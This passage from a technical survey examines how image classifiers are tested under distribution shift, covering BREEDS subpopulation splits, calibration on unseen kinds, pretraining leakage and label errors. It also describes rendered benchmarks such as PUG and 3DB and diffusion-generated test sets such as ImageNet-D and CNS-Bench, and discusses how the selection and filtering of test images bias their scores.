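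| Entity-13 | 13 | 20 | Mammal, furniture |
| Entity-30 | 30 | 8 | Insect, footwear |
| Living-17 | 17 | 4 | Dog, bear |
| Non-living-26 | 26 | 4 | Car, hat |

In Living-17, the four kinds of dog are bloodhound, Pekinese, Great Pyrenees and papillon. The random split put the first two in the source and the other two in the target. A model therefore trains on about 1,300 photos each of bloodhounds and Pekinese, all labelled "dog", along with photos from the other 16 superclasses. Source accuracy is measured on new photos of the same two breeds, and target accuracy on photos of Great Pyrenees and papillons. The model can answer with any of the 17 labels. It might mistake a Great Pyrenees, a large white dog, for a fox, because one of the two kinds of fox in training is the Arctic fox.

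### Accuracy on unseen kinds

In the original tests, now mainly of historical interest, most models lost more than 30% accuracy on unseen kinds. Santurkar and colleagues summarise the loss as relative accuracy:

relative accuracy = target accuracy / source accuracy

These are their results for a ResNet-50 with standard training (all figures in percent):

| Task | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Relative accuracy | Target accuracy after retraining the last layer |
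|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 91.5 | 62.5 | 68.3 | 79.3 |
| Entity-30 | 89.3 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 77.6 |
| Living-17 | 92.4 | 58.2 | 63.0 | 86.0 |
| Non-living-26 | 88.1 | 41.8 | 47.5 | 76.6 |

Relative accuracy makes it easier to compare training methods that also change source accuracy. It is useful only alongside the raw scores, because a model that guesses at random has a relative accuracy of about 100%.

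For the last column, they retrained only the last layer, using labelled photos of the target kinds. The large gains show that features learned from bloodhounds and Pekinese also help to identify other dogs. But accuracy remained below both the source accuracy and that of networks trained entirely on the target kinds. The retrained scores are slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the learning rate that gave the best accuracy on the test photos.

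### Attempts to reduce the drop

Santurkar and colleagues tried several training methods designed for other kinds of robustness. Two sometimes helped a little: adversarial training, which uses small worst-case pixel changes, and "erase noise", which hides a random block of each photo. Neither raised relative accuracy by more than a few points. With moderate adversarial training, for example, ResNet-50's relative accuracy rose from 68.3% to 70.1% on Entity-13 but fell from 63.0% to 61.6% on Living-17. Target accuracy on Living-17 has a margin of error of more than 2 points, so many of these differences could be due to chance.

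Stylised training uses photos repainted in artistic styles to make models rely less on texture. It lowered a ResNet-18's target accuracy on Living-17 from 58.2% to 44.0%, and its source accuracy from 92.0% to 79.2%. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that texture may be an important feature in these tasks. An unseen kind of animal may, for example, share fur or scales with the kinds in training.

Later methods target the problem more directly. *Encoding Hierarchical Information in Neural Networks Helps in Subpopulation Shift* (Mukherjee, Garg and Roy, 2021) gives a network a separate output for each level of the hierarchy and trains the finer levels only on photos that the coarser levels classified correctly. This raised accuracy on unseen kinds by up to 3% and made mistakes up to 11% less severe, measured by the number of steps in the hierarchy between the wrong answer and the right one.

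*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) tests classifiers that learn what each class looks like and choose the class that best accounts for a new image. Trained from scratch on Living-17 and Entity-30, they had higher target accuracy than the original BREEDS models with the same source accuracy. The advantage was much larger on Entity-30.

### How people did

Santurkar and colleagues tested whether people could match the unseen kinds to their superclass, because a drop in model accuracy would mean little if the match were unclear. They showed crowd workers 20 source photos from each of two unnamed superclasses and asked them to sort 12 new photos into the two groups. The workers were only slightly less accurate on unseen kinds than on familiar ones, and on Entity-30 and Living-17 the difference was within the margin of error. Given the same two-way choices, the best model,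 a DenseNet-121, was more accurate than the workers on familiar kinds but less accurate on unseen ones.

This comparison favours people, because the "unseen" kinds were new only to the models. The researchers hid the names of the groups to stop workers from using prior knowledge, but anyone shown bloodhounds and Pekinese will think of dogs, and many people will have seen a papillon before.

The full task is also more ambiguous than the two-way choice the workers faced. In Non-living-26, the training cars are racing cars and the Model T, and the training trucks are fire engines and pickups. The model must then label an ambulance "car" rather than "truck". Because the study paired superclasses at random, workers rarely had to choose between two that are so easily confused. Their high scores therefore don't show that people would agree with the benchmark's labels on all 26 superclasses.

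### Why scores from different tasks are hard to compare

Broader superclasses usually mean a larger shift. In Entity-13, a model learns "mammal" from animals such as tigers and dugongs, then has to recognise llamas and armadillos. The dogs in Living-17 are much more alike. But Entity-13 also has fewer labels to confuse, has more training photos per label, and trains the model on ten kinds of each superclass, compared with two in Living-17. ResNet-50's higher target accuracy on Entity-13 therefore doesn't show that the shift was easier to handle.

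The number of kinds in training matters even when the number of photos stays the same. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) tested this with 25 broad ImageNet classes in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*. A ResNet-50's accuracy on unseen kinds rose from 26.1% with one training kind per class to 45.8% with four.

Scores also depend on which kinds are in the target. Santurkar and colleagues tried easier splits, where the source and target kinds were close in the hierarchy, and harder ones, where they were farther apart. Source accuracy hardly changed, but target accuracy varied greatly. Each of the four standard tasks uses a single random split, so another split could produce noticeably different scores, especially in the two tasks with only two training kinds per superclass.

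### Confidence on unseen kinds

Su and colleagues also reran Living-17 and Non-living-26 with five network designs, all trained from scratch. Accuracy fell by 29 to 39 points, much as it had in 2020. ResNet-18, from 2015, had the highest target accuracy on both tasks, ahead of the more recent ConvNeXt and vision transformer.

The models barely registered that anything had changed. On Living-17, ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 32.4 points, but its average confidence in its chosen answer fell by only 8.9 points, from 93.4% to 84.4%. To measure this mismatch, Su and colleagues sort the predictions into 15 bins by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error (ECE):

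ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · | accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b |

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total. A model has an ECE of zero if its accuracy matches its confidence at every level, so that it is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident, for example. ResNet-50's ECE on Living-17 was 4.5 points on familiar kinds and 27.6 on unseen ones.

Models lose more confidence when image quality changes than when they see unseen kinds of a familiar class. Su and colleagues applied the ImageNet-C corruptions to photos of familiar kinds and compared the two effects at the same loss of accuracy. On Living-17, the corruptions lowered confidence by 19.0 points on average, about twice as much as unseen kinds did.

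Temperature scaling, a standard correction, makes all of a model's predictions less confident by the same rule. Tuning it on familiar kinds reduced the ECE on unseen kinds only from 27.6 to 19.6 points. Low confidence was also a poor way to detect unseen kinds. On the ImageNet-based tasks, a confidence threshold that flagged 5% of photos of familiar kinds caught only 12% to 16% of photos of unseen ones.

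### Pretrained models have probably met the held-out kinds

Su and colleagues trained their models from scratch to avoid leaks from pretraining, since the BREEDS target kinds are themselves ImageNet classes. A network pretrained on ImageNet has already learned to label Great Pyrenees and papillons as separate classes, so leaving both out of later training does not make them new to the network.

*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) found signs of the same problem in PACS, the collection of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches. When the test images were photos, training only a new last layer on an ImageNet-pretrained network worked better than training the whole network. The paper takes this as evidence that the pretraining data resembled the test data, and it calls training from scratch the safest choice.

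Models trained on web images have probably seen the held-out kinds, just as they have probably seen common corruptions. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, searched large training sets for copies of benchmark images. Every benchmark they analysed, including ImageNet's validation set, had some images in the pretraining sets. Rates of identical images tended to be below 3%, and rates of near-identical images reached 7%. These figures understate the problem for BREEDS, because any photo of a papillon makes the breed familiar, even if it isn't a copy of a test photo.

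CLIP's scores fit this explanation. Novack, McAuley and colleagues (2023), in *CHiLS*, tested a large CLIP model on all four tasks without training it on any of them. They first gave it the names of the superclasses, then the names of the narrower kinds, and converted its answers back to superclasses (accuracy in percent):

| Task | Superclass names | Names of the narrower kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 77.5 | 92.6 |
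| Entity-30 | 70.3 | 88.9 |
| Living-17 | 91.1 | 93.8 |
| Non-living-26 | 79.8 | 90.7 |

These scores are averages over different shifts, so they can't be compared directly with the target accuracies above. But the gains from more specific names suggest that CLIP could already recognize many of the kinds. Some of its errors with superclass names probably came from vague labels rather than unfamiliar objects.

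To test a pretrained model fairly, researchers need kinds that were absent from its pretraining. Su and colleagues tested a ResNet-50, pretrained on the standard 1,000 ImageNet classes, on 3,872 kinds found only in the larger version of ImageNet. Its accuracy was 28.0 points lower on unseen kinds than on familiar ones, compared with 30.3 points lower for a network trained from scratch. Pretraining hardly reduced the accuracy gap, although it did make the model's confidence respond more to the unseen kinds. A model trained on hundreds of millions of web images might do better, but it would be difficult to find kinds of common objects that it has never seen.

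Pretraining is less of a problem when researchers use the hierarchy for another purpose. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tests methods that output a set of possible labels meant to contain the right one with a chosen probability. It uses the BREEDS approach to divide ImageNet into broad domains, then varies how often each domain appears in the test data. Because the test concerns changing proportions, the kinds do not need to be new to the model.

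### Wrong labels in the animal classes

BREEDS also inherits ImageNet's labelling errors. In *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) asked experts to check the 13,450 validation photos in ImageNet's 269 wild animal classes, and found that 12.3% had the wrong label. The rate was 7% for birds and 27% for reptiles.

Four of the ten worst classes are in Living-17. The experts rejected 96% of the photos of rock crabs, 92% of kit foxes, 82% of night snakes and 62% of mud turtles. Night snakes are in the source, and the other three classes are in the target. With 50 validation photos per class, those three account for about 125 wrong labels among the 1,700 target photos, or 7%.

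Many of these errors leave the superclass correct. Most of the "kit fox" photos show young foxes of other species, probably because a young fox is also called a kit, but "fox" is still the right answer. If some of them show grey or Arctic foxes, which are both in the Living-17 training set, those photos do not test an unseen kind. Such errors would make the shift milder than intended and raise target accuracy. A photo of an animal from a different superclass would lower target accuracy, because a model that recognised the animal correctly would be marked wrong.

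The audit leaves out domestic breeds, so it gives no error rate for the dogs and domestic cats. It also covers only validation photos, though the training photos may well have similar errors.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Researchers now also use BREEDS to test methods that estimate a model's accuracy on new photos that nobody has labelled. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, introduced a simple one called average thresholded confidence (ATC). It uses labelled source photos to find a confidence threshold t, then applies the threshold to the new photos:

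share of source photos with confidence below t = source error

estimated target error = share of target photos with confidence below t

If a model gets 10% of source photos wrong, t is set so that 10% of its confidence scores on source photos fall below it. If 25% of its scores on new photos fall below t, its estimated accuracy on them is 75%.

The method depends on confidence falling with accuracy, so BREEDS is a hard test for it. Garg and colleagues tried it on corrupted and newly collected photos of both familiar and unseen kinds. On Living-17, the best version's estimates were off by an average of 4.2 points for familiar kinds and 11.4 for unseen ones. It still beat the earlier methods in their comparison. They also proved that no method can work for every shift without some assumption about the classifier or the shift.

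*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model, such as CLIP, as a reference. Its method, FRAP, rescales CLIP's confidence to match that of the model under test. It then averages the two models' predictions, giving more weight to the more confident one, and measures how well the tested model agrees with the result. If the tested model classifies a papillon as a fox with 90% confidence, ATC would probably count that answer as correct, but FRAP can mark it as doubtful if CLIP's top prediction is "dog".

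The table gives the average error of each method's estimates, in percentage points. COTT is the best earlier method overall in their comparison. The ATC figures differ from those of Garg and colleagues because the two papers tested different sets of trained models.

| Task | Kinds | ATC | COTT | FRAP with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | Familiar | 6.18 | 3.14 | 8.29 |
| Entity-13 | Unseen | 8.39 | 5.76 | 5.90 |
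| Entity-30 | Familiar | 5.28 | 2.30 | 6.94 |
| Entity-30 | Unseen | 7.33 | 5.93 | 5.54 |
| Living-17 | Familiar | 6.86 | 4.09 | 8.55 |
| Living-17 | Unseen | 9.26 | 7.75 | 5.37 |
| Non-living-26 | Familiar | 7.98 | 3.72 | 9.30 |
| Non-living-26 | Unseen | 8.85 | 5.83 | 6.66 |

ATC and COTT are less accurate on unseen kinds than on familiar ones in all four tasks, while FRAP with CLIP is more accurate on unseen kinds. It beats COTT on unseen kinds only in Living-17 and Entity-30, and it is much less accurate than COTT on familiar kinds.

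The tested model wasn't trained on the held-out kinds, but CLIP probably was, which may explain part of FRAP's advantage. It can't be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues also tried SigLIP, another web-trained model, and its estimates were worse on unseen kinds than on familiar ones in three of the four tasks. The results are more relevant to a classifier given common objects missing from its own training set than to one given objects that are also new to CLIP.

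## Rendered scenes: benchmarks made entirely in a graphics engine

A graphics engine, the kind of software used to make video games and animated films, lets a tester choose an object's angle, size and lighting. This isn't possible in BREEDS, which uses ImageNet's photos as they are. The tester specifies the 3D object, its position, size and surface, and where the lamps and camera are, and the engine draws the picture. To turn a mug by 45 degrees, the tester changes only the number that sets its rotation.

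The scene description also supplies exact labels. *Perceptual Taxonomy* (2025), a test of visual reasoning, uses both rendered scenes and real photos. The engine gave the position and outline of every rendered object, but the researchers had to use other vision models to estimate these for the photos. An engine can also produce every combination of settings, including ones photographers would rarely find, such as an elephant in a boxing ring.

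### Simple shapes and three kinds of shift

The plainest rendered sets contain only basic shapes. The coloured version of dSprites shows flat squares, ellipses and hearts, and Shapes3D shows a solid object in a bare room. Wiles and colleagues used both, along with other image sets, to compare training methods. In a typical test the model has to name the shape, and colour is incidental. All combinations of shape and colour are equally common in the test set, while the training set differs in one of three ways:

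- Spurious correlation, the correlation shift described earlier: most squares are red and most hearts are blue, for example.
- Low-data drift: one value is scarce, so p_train(red) is far below p_test(red).
- Unseen data shift, a form of diversity shift: one value is missing, so p_train(red) = 0 but p_test(red) > 0. Training must include at least two other colours, which gives the model a chance to learn that colour doesn't matter.

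These three cover every possible change in how the two attributes occur, because

p(shape, colour) = p(shape | colour) · p(colour)

A spurious correlation changes the first factor, and scarce or missing colours change the second.

No method was best everywhere, but the results on the study's six datasets show a pattern. Under spurious correlation, the best method on average was CycleGAN, a generative model that repaints training images with a different incidental attribute. Pretraining on ImageNet did best when an attribute value was scarce. With unseen values, pretraining also did best on the four sets of simple objects, but not on the two sets of real images, which show tissue slides and wildlife. The best method on simple objects may therefore not be the best on real images.

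Results also depended on which attribute was the label. On dSprites, every method handled unseen values perfectly when colour was the label and shape was the incidental attribute, but not when the roles were reversed.

### A million pictures of one object

Realistic scenes have more attributes to vary, so the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten values for each of six factors, such as pose, size, material, light, camera angle and background, give a million pictures of a single object. *PUG* (Bordes et al., 2023) reports a rendering time of about one second per picture on one graphics processor. On the 64 processors used there, rendering every combination would take more than four hours for one object and more than four months for 724 objects.

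Changing one factor at a time from a default scene takes only 55 pictures per object (the default plus nine other values for each of the six factors). A random sample is a compromise between this and rendering all million combinations. Ten thousand scenes would cover 1% of the combinations, but any particular pair of values, such as brushed metal under red light, would appear about 100 times. That is enough to estimate roughly how two factors act together, but not how all six do.

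### PUG: scoring classifiers factor by factor

Photorealistic Unreal Graphics (PUG) is a family of datasets that researchers at Meta made with the Unreal game engine. Two of the datasets handle the problem of numbers in opposite ways.

PUG: Animals contains every combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, three sizes, four surface textures and four camera angles, 215,040 pictures in all. Researchers can hold back any part of it for testing. A ResNet-50 trained on 50 of the backgrounds was right 80% of the time on the other 14, but its accuracy was much lower when it was trained on only 30 and tested on the other 34. Showing a few animals on every background during training made the network worse on the held-out combinations, perhaps because it learned to associate the extra backgrounds with those few animals. Showing some animals in every texture could have caused the same problem, but it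 improved accuracy.

PUG: ImageNet covers more objects by changing one factor at a time. It has 724 3D objects from 151 ImageNet classes. Each appears on 64 backgrounds, at 18 camera angles and 18 angles of its own, in six altered sizes, with nine textures and under seven lights. That makes 122 pictures per object and 88,328 in all. Researchers run a finished classifier on the pictures and average its accuracy over the values of each factor. These are some of the 2023 results, in percent:

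| Model | ImageNet photos | Camera turned sideways | Camera rolled | Size | Texture | Light | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.5 | 38.1 | 26.9 | 35.7 | 27.0 | 13.6 | 29.5 |
| ViT-Base | 84.3 | 37.5 | 31.7 | 33.0 | 28.5 | 4.1 | 26.6 |
| Swin | 83.6 | 56.0 | 41.8 | 52.9 | 40.1 | 19.1 | 42.0 |
| DINOv2 | 84.5 | 45.6 | 37.4 | 43.1 | 35.0 | 6.1 | 30.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 72.8 | 52.3 | 35.7 | 50.6 | 41.1 | 4.3 | 33.0 |

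Swin is slightly less accurate than ViT-Base on photos but at least 10 points more accurate on every factor in the table. Bordes and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on any factor. But the test had little power. The correlation for camera roll was 0.61 with a p-value of 0.08, which implies a sample of only about nine models.

The paper describes the light factor as light intensity, but its seven values are colours: white, red, green, blue, cyan, magenta and yellow. The light pictures are also set in an opera house, while those for camera, pose, size and texture are set on a bare salt flat. The very low scores in the light column therefore combine the effects of coloured light and a different scene.

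The figures also measure accuracy itself, not the drop in accuracy from a default picture. ResNet-50 scores 35.7% on size, but some of its errors may be on objects it wouldn't recognise at any size. It is safer to compare factors on the same salt flat. For example, rolling the camera lowers ResNet-50's accuracy more than turning it sideways does.

### Combining factors and following up failures

Testing one factor at a time can miss failures that appear only when two factors change together. Let A be a model's accuracy. The interaction between two changes is

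A(both) − A(first only) − A(second only) + A(neither)

A test that changes one factor at a time measures the last three terms but not the first. Suppose a model recognises 90% of mugs in the default scene, 80% with an odd material and 80% from an odd angle. If the two losses added up, it would recognise 70% with both changes. But it may rely on the handle when the material is odd and on the material when the handle is hidden. With both clues gone, accuracy might be 10%, an interaction of −60 points.

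*3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that renders scenes in the 3D program Blender and runs a vision model on them. A ResNet-18 usually recognised an orange at double size but failed at that size against one sunlit mountain background. Averaging the results by size, or testing only the default scene, would have missed this failure.

The tool also helps researchers test explanations for a network's errors. The network was worse at recognising a coffee mug when the inside was visible. Leclerc and colleagues noticed that mugs in ImageNet usually contain coffee, so to test whether the contents mattered, they filled the virtual mug with different mixtures of coffee, milk and water. From only 20.7% of viewpoints did the network give the same answer for every mixture. It was most likely to answer "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee, and adding water shifted its answers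 towards "bucket".

*Design and Implementation of an Unreal Engine 5 Plugin* (Gutbier, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at the University of Bamberg, is a smaller example of full crossing. It renders seven ImageNet classes under every combination of six factors, producing 86,016 images. The best of eight classifiers, a large ConvNeXt, classified 37.5% of them correctly. Fog lowers accuracy on ImageNet-C but raised it here, presumably by hiding distracting background detail.

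### Rendered tests of vision-language models

Rendered scenes can show which step of a task a vision-language model fails at. PUG: SPAR tests models such as CLIP by having them choose a caption for scenes of increasing complexity. In its plainest setting, the best model identified a single animal correctly 94.5% of the time. But when ten models had to choose between captions placing the animal on the left or the right, they scored between 47% and 52%, about the same as guessing. The best model's trouble with position therefore didn't come from failing to recognise the animal.

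Even a rendered benchmark can change more than one thing at a time. The best accuracy at naming one animal fell to 78% across ten backgrounds, but the captions in that test also named the background, which raised the number of choices from 32 to 320. Bordes and colleagues take the drop as evidence that the models are not robust to backgrounds, though some of it may come from the larger number of choices.

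Arnould, Khazem and Ali Mehenni (2025) render chess and poker scenes in Blender for *BYO-Eval*. They compare their method to an eye test because the pictures get harder in small steps while everything else stays fixed. To test counting under blur, they combine one to four objects with five levels of blur and make several pictures of each combination. GPT-4.1 counted up to five chess pieces very accurately. With larger numbers it slightly overestimated the chess pieces, but it underestimated playing cards by a wide margin. When asked where a piece stood on a four-by-four board, Llama 4 Scout kept naming rows and columns that didn't exist, probably because it answered as if the board were the standard eight by eight.

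*SynDORBench* (2026) applies the same approach to pictures of people. It varies the lighting, scene, camera angle, body pose and viewing distance, and tests whether a model can tell if a person is present and what the person is doing. Someone choosing a model for a security camera could use such a test to find the distance or light level at which the model starts to fail.

### Separating the rendered look from the factor

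A model may fail on a rendered mug because of the viewing angle or because the image doesn't look like a photograph. *SpaRRTa* (2026), which tests spatial understanding with Unreal scenes, describes its near-photorealistic images as in-distribution for common vision models. However, *Physical AI Smart Spaces* (2026), a benchmark for tracking with many cameras, reports that models trained only on its simulator tend to overfit to the simulator's lighting, materials and textures, which suggests that rendered and real images still differ in ways that affect models.

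Rendered scenes can also be easier for models than real ones. *4DCodeBench* (2026) asks AI agents to reconstruct 100 synthetic and 100 real moving scenes in code, and most models did worse on the real scenes. On a question-answering score, Claude Opus 5.5 nearly matched GPT-6 Astra on synthetic scenes (0.88 against 0.90) but fell further behind on real footage (0.78 against 0.85). The real scenes may also have had more complicated content, so appearance alone may not explain the lower scores.

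For PUG: ImageNet, Bordes and colleagues checked whether a ResNet-101 recognised each class at least once. It never recognised three of the 151 classes (submarine, shirt and loupe). They assume that failures in the other classes are probably due to the changed factors. This check is weak because a class passes with a single success. Locomotives passed with an accuracy of 0.31%, and the rendered look could still have caused most of the failures.

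A plain control scene gives better evidence. Leclerc and colleagues first rendered each object in an easy pose on a white background and compared the ResNet-18's accuracy with its accuracy on ImageNet photos of the same class. Here are five of their 16 objects, in percent:

| Object | Rendered on white | ImageNet photos |
|---|---|---|
| Lemon | 100.0 | 76.0 |
| Banana | 96.8 | 82.0 |
| Drill | 63.3 | 40.0 |
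| Bowl | 17.5 | 84.0 |
| Mug | 13.4 | 42.0 |

The lemon is a good test object because any failure in a harder scene must come from something the researchers changed. The network usually failed on the bowl and the mug before the researchers changed anything, so those two are poor test objects.

Gutbier used a similar control, with a front view, the original material, white light and no fog. The best model scored 70.5% on these pictures, 33 points above its overall score. Because both sets are rendered, this difference should mostly reflect the added changes. ImageNet-9 similarly compares one pasted picture with another. The comparison can still mislead if the engine renders some settings less realistically than others, for example metal less realistically than matte plastic.

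The most direct check of rendered results is to rebuild the scenes with real objects. Leclerc and colleagues made a 3D copy of a studio room and rendered objects in it. For each object, they picked five renderings that the network got right and five that it got wrong, then arranged the real object in the real room to match each rendering and took a photo. The network's success or failure on the photo matched its result on the rendering 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement was lower for metal objects such as the hammer. The experiment covers one network and one room, but it shows that many of the failures were not caused by the renderer.

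Rebuilding scenes by hand is slow, so *Physical AI Smart Spaces* uses a generative model to change the lighting and textures in each rendered frame. The positions, camera settings and labels are meant to stay the same. Any change in accuracy should then come from appearance, provided the generative model hasn't also moved or reshaped anything.

Arnould and colleagues compared eight models' predictions on rendered and real pictures, using a sample of 80 images. For six of the models, the correlation between the two sets of predictions was above 0.9. But if the number of objects varied across the sample, the variation in correct answers would produce a high correlation even if the models made different mistakes on rendered and real pictures.

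Leinberger (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Vision Foundation Models on an ImageNet Class-Subset*, found that average accuracy on two new datasets rendered in Unreal Engine was about as low as on ObjectNet, a set of photos of real objects at unusual angles. The models may still fail on these benchmarks for different reasons. DINOv2 and DINOv3 held up much better than ResNet-50 on the rendered images, but all three models had trouble with objects seen from above.

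### Few objects and arbitrary frequencies

A rendered benchmark can contain many pictures but few distinct objects. Gutbier's 86,016 pictures show just 28 objects, four for each class, so they measure precisely how a model handles those objects but are poor evidence of how it handles hammers or umbrellas in general. Gutbier used only free 3D models and found five usable ones for only three of the seven classes. Oranges were excluded because they became unrecognisable when their material or lighting changed. PUG: ImageNet has nearly five objects per class, but it covers only 151 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and the quality of its 3D models varies widely.

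*Ultimate3D* (2026) identifies the same two limits on rendered images: how detailed the 3D models are and how few of them exist. It renders a rough guide to fix the camera angle, then has an image generator draw the final picture. The benchmarks ImageNet-D and CNS-Bench also use image generators for their test images. These generators can draw many more kinds of object, but they sometimes ignore part of an instruction.

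How often each condition appears in a rendered set is also arbitrary. PUG: ImageNet's camera-roll pictures tilt the camera by at least 45 degrees, and its backgrounds include a space station and elven ruins. An average over such pictures doesn't estimate how often a model will fail in use. Because the settings of every picture are recorded, a user who knows how common each condition is in practice can weight the accuracy on each condition accordingly, much as the average accuracy on Waterbirds weights each group by its share of the training set.

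If a model recognises 80% of upright chairs and 20% of upside-down ones, its unweighted average accuracy is 50%. Where 99% of chairs are upright, its expected accuracy is 79.4%. Weighting by orientation like this works only if the accuracies on rendered chairs hold for real ones and the other test conditions resemble those where the model is used.

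## ImageNet-D and CNS-Bench: test images made by diffusion models

With an image generator, a tester can get a picture of a backpack in a wheat field, or of a leather backpack, by writing a one-sentence prompt, whereas a graphics engine needs a 3D model of every object. Most of these generators are diffusion models. In training, a diffusion model receives captioned pictures with noise added and learns to estimate the noise. To make a new picture, it starts from random noise and removes some of it at each of, say, 100 steps, with an encoded version of the prompt guiding every step. The early steps determine the layout, and the later ones add detail.

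### ImageNet-D

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *ImageNet-D*, used the open generator Stable Diffusion to build a test of object recognition in four steps:

1. Pair each of 113 kinds of object with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, and turn each pair into a prompt, such as "a knitted backpack".
2. Generate the images and label each one with the object in its prompt.
3. Run four "surrogate" models, three versions of CLIP and a ResNet-50, and keep only the images that all four get wrong.
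4. Have people check that the remaining images show the right object.

The final set has 4,835 images, of which 3,764 vary the background, 573 the material and 498 the texture. In one, a bench stands in a swimming pool and CLIP labels the bench "swimming trunks".

These are some of the 2024 results, now mainly of historical interest (accuracy in percent):

| Model | ImageNet photos | ImageNet-D |
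|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 67.7 | 12.6 |
| ViT-L/16 | 68.7 | 9.3 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0 | 21.9 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8 | 72.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 89.1 | 72.0 |

The last two models are chatbots. Their scores aren't comparable with the others because the chatbots chose between only two labels, the right one and the wrong one that a CLIP model rated most likely, so guessing would score 50%.

### How selecting failures changes the scores

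The third step accounts for much of the difficulty. Before that step, the largest CLIP model recognised about 94% to 96% of the generated images. That model was also one of the surrogates, so its score on the selected images is necessarily zero. The surrogates got at least 111,098 generated images right, which suggests that the final set is less than 5% of all the generated images.

Other evidence suggests that generated images are fairly easy to classify when nobody selects the ones that models get wrong. In *GenSyn10*, Khan, Anwar and Hassan (2026) used three recent generators to make images of the ten CIFAR-10 classes in varied scenes, then tested classifiers trained on the real CIFAR-10 photos. The best classifier scored 98.8% on real photos and 96.9% on generated ones, while a ResNet-50 fell from 93.7% to 84.7%.

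Zhang and colleagues also selected the ordinary ImageNet photos that the surrogates got wrong. CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 11.1% on these photos and MiniGPT-4 scored 65.2%, both lower than on ImageNet-D. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that generated images expose failures about as well as natural ones do. But it also means that selection can produce a drop this large without any change of background, texture or material, so ResNet-101's 55-point drop doesn't measure the effect of those changes.

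Selection can also distort comparisons between models. Phang, Chen and colleagues studied this with language tasks in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). They used 18 models in turn to filter out easy questions, then tested all 18 on what remained. On one task, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The ranking depended on which model did the filtering, and models built on the same base as the filtering model did especially badly.

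ImageNet-D, like CounterAnimal, should put CLIP models at a disadvantage, since three of its four surrogates are versions of CLIP. The other CLIP models still beat the ordinary classifiers, so their real advantage on such images may be larger than the scores show.

A similar problem affects Zhang and colleagues' comparison with ImageNet-C. They found that AugMix and three other training methods that improve ImageNet-C scores did not help on ImageNet-D, but all the models were ResNet-50s, and a ResNet-50 was one of the surrogates. The models' scores ranged only from 8.8% to 10.2%, which leaves little room to see whether a method helps.

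### Selection also collects wrong labels

If the generator draws a bucket when the prompt asks for a backpack, a classifier that correctly answers "bucket" is marked wrong. Selecting images on which the surrogate models fail makes such cases more common. Suppose 1% of the generated images show the wrong object, and the surrogates all fail on these and on 5% of the correctly labelled images. Wrong labels then make up 1/(1 + 4.95), or about 17%, of the selected images. Similarly, Phang and colleagues found that their filtering favoured questions on which human annotators disagreed.

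ImageNet-D therefore depends heavily on its human checks. Graduate students went through the images first. Crowd workers then said whether they could recognise the named object in each image and whether the thing pictured could be used as that object. The researchers collected ten sets of answers per image and discarded those from workers who failed hidden test questions. Agreement on a sample of the images was 91.09%.

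The workers' task is easier than the classifier's because they are given the object's name, and someone may accept "ladle" for a shape they would not have called a ladle unprompted. If the remaining 9% are doubtful labels, they could explain almost a third of MiniGPT-4's 28% error rate but little of ResNet-101's 87%.

Another experiment suggests that some of the difficulty comes from unfamiliarity with generated images. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on extra data, either generated images that the surrogates had classified correctly or the same number of ImageNet photos. Its ImageNet-D accuracy was 27.9% after training on the generated images and 10.4% after training on the photos. On ObjectNet, which consists of real photos, training on the generated images gave an advantage of only 1.3 points.

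### CNS-Bench

Adding "in heavy snow" to a prompt introduces the snow all at once rather than by degrees. It can also change the whole composition, so pictures made with and without the phrase may differ in much more than the weather. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with sliders that strengthen a change gradually.

A slider is a small set of adjustments to the generator's weights. Training fits the adjustments to the difference between two prompts, such as "a picture of a red fox" and "a picture of a red fox in heavy snow". The generator then uses the weights

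θ* = θ + s · θ_slider

where θ stands for the original weights and s for the strength of the shift. At s = 0 the picture has no added snow. The slider acts only during the last 75% of the denoising steps, when the layout is largely settled, so the fox should keep its place and pose as the snow builds up.

Dünkel and colleagues trained a separate slider for each combination of 100 ImageNet classes and 14 shifts. Eight shifts are styles, such as cartoon, painting and tattoo, and six are weather or haze, such as snow, fog and sandstorm. They made each picture at six strengths from 0 to 2.5. To make the pictures more like ImageNet's, they also used its photos to learn a new "word" for each class, which replaces the class name in the prompt.

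### Filtering out pictures that lose their object

A strong slider can erase the object along with the original look. Dünkel and colleagues measured this on a sample of snow and cartoon pictures, using automatic checks for the easy cases and human annotators for the rest. The class was still clear in 98% of pictures at slider strength 1 but in only 71% at strength 2.5. Without a filter, many of the unclear pictures would count as classifier errors.

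Their filter computes four similarity scores and removes a picture if at least two are too low. Two scores compare the picture with text that names the class. The other two compare it with its unshifted version, one using CLIP's features and one using DINOv2's. On the labelled sample, the filter caught 88% of the bad pictures and wrongly removed 12% of the good ones. An earlier method, which uses only CLIP's text scores, caught 90% of the bad pictures but wrongly removed 36% of the good ones. The earlier method tended to remove hard pictures, which made the shifts look less harmful than they were.

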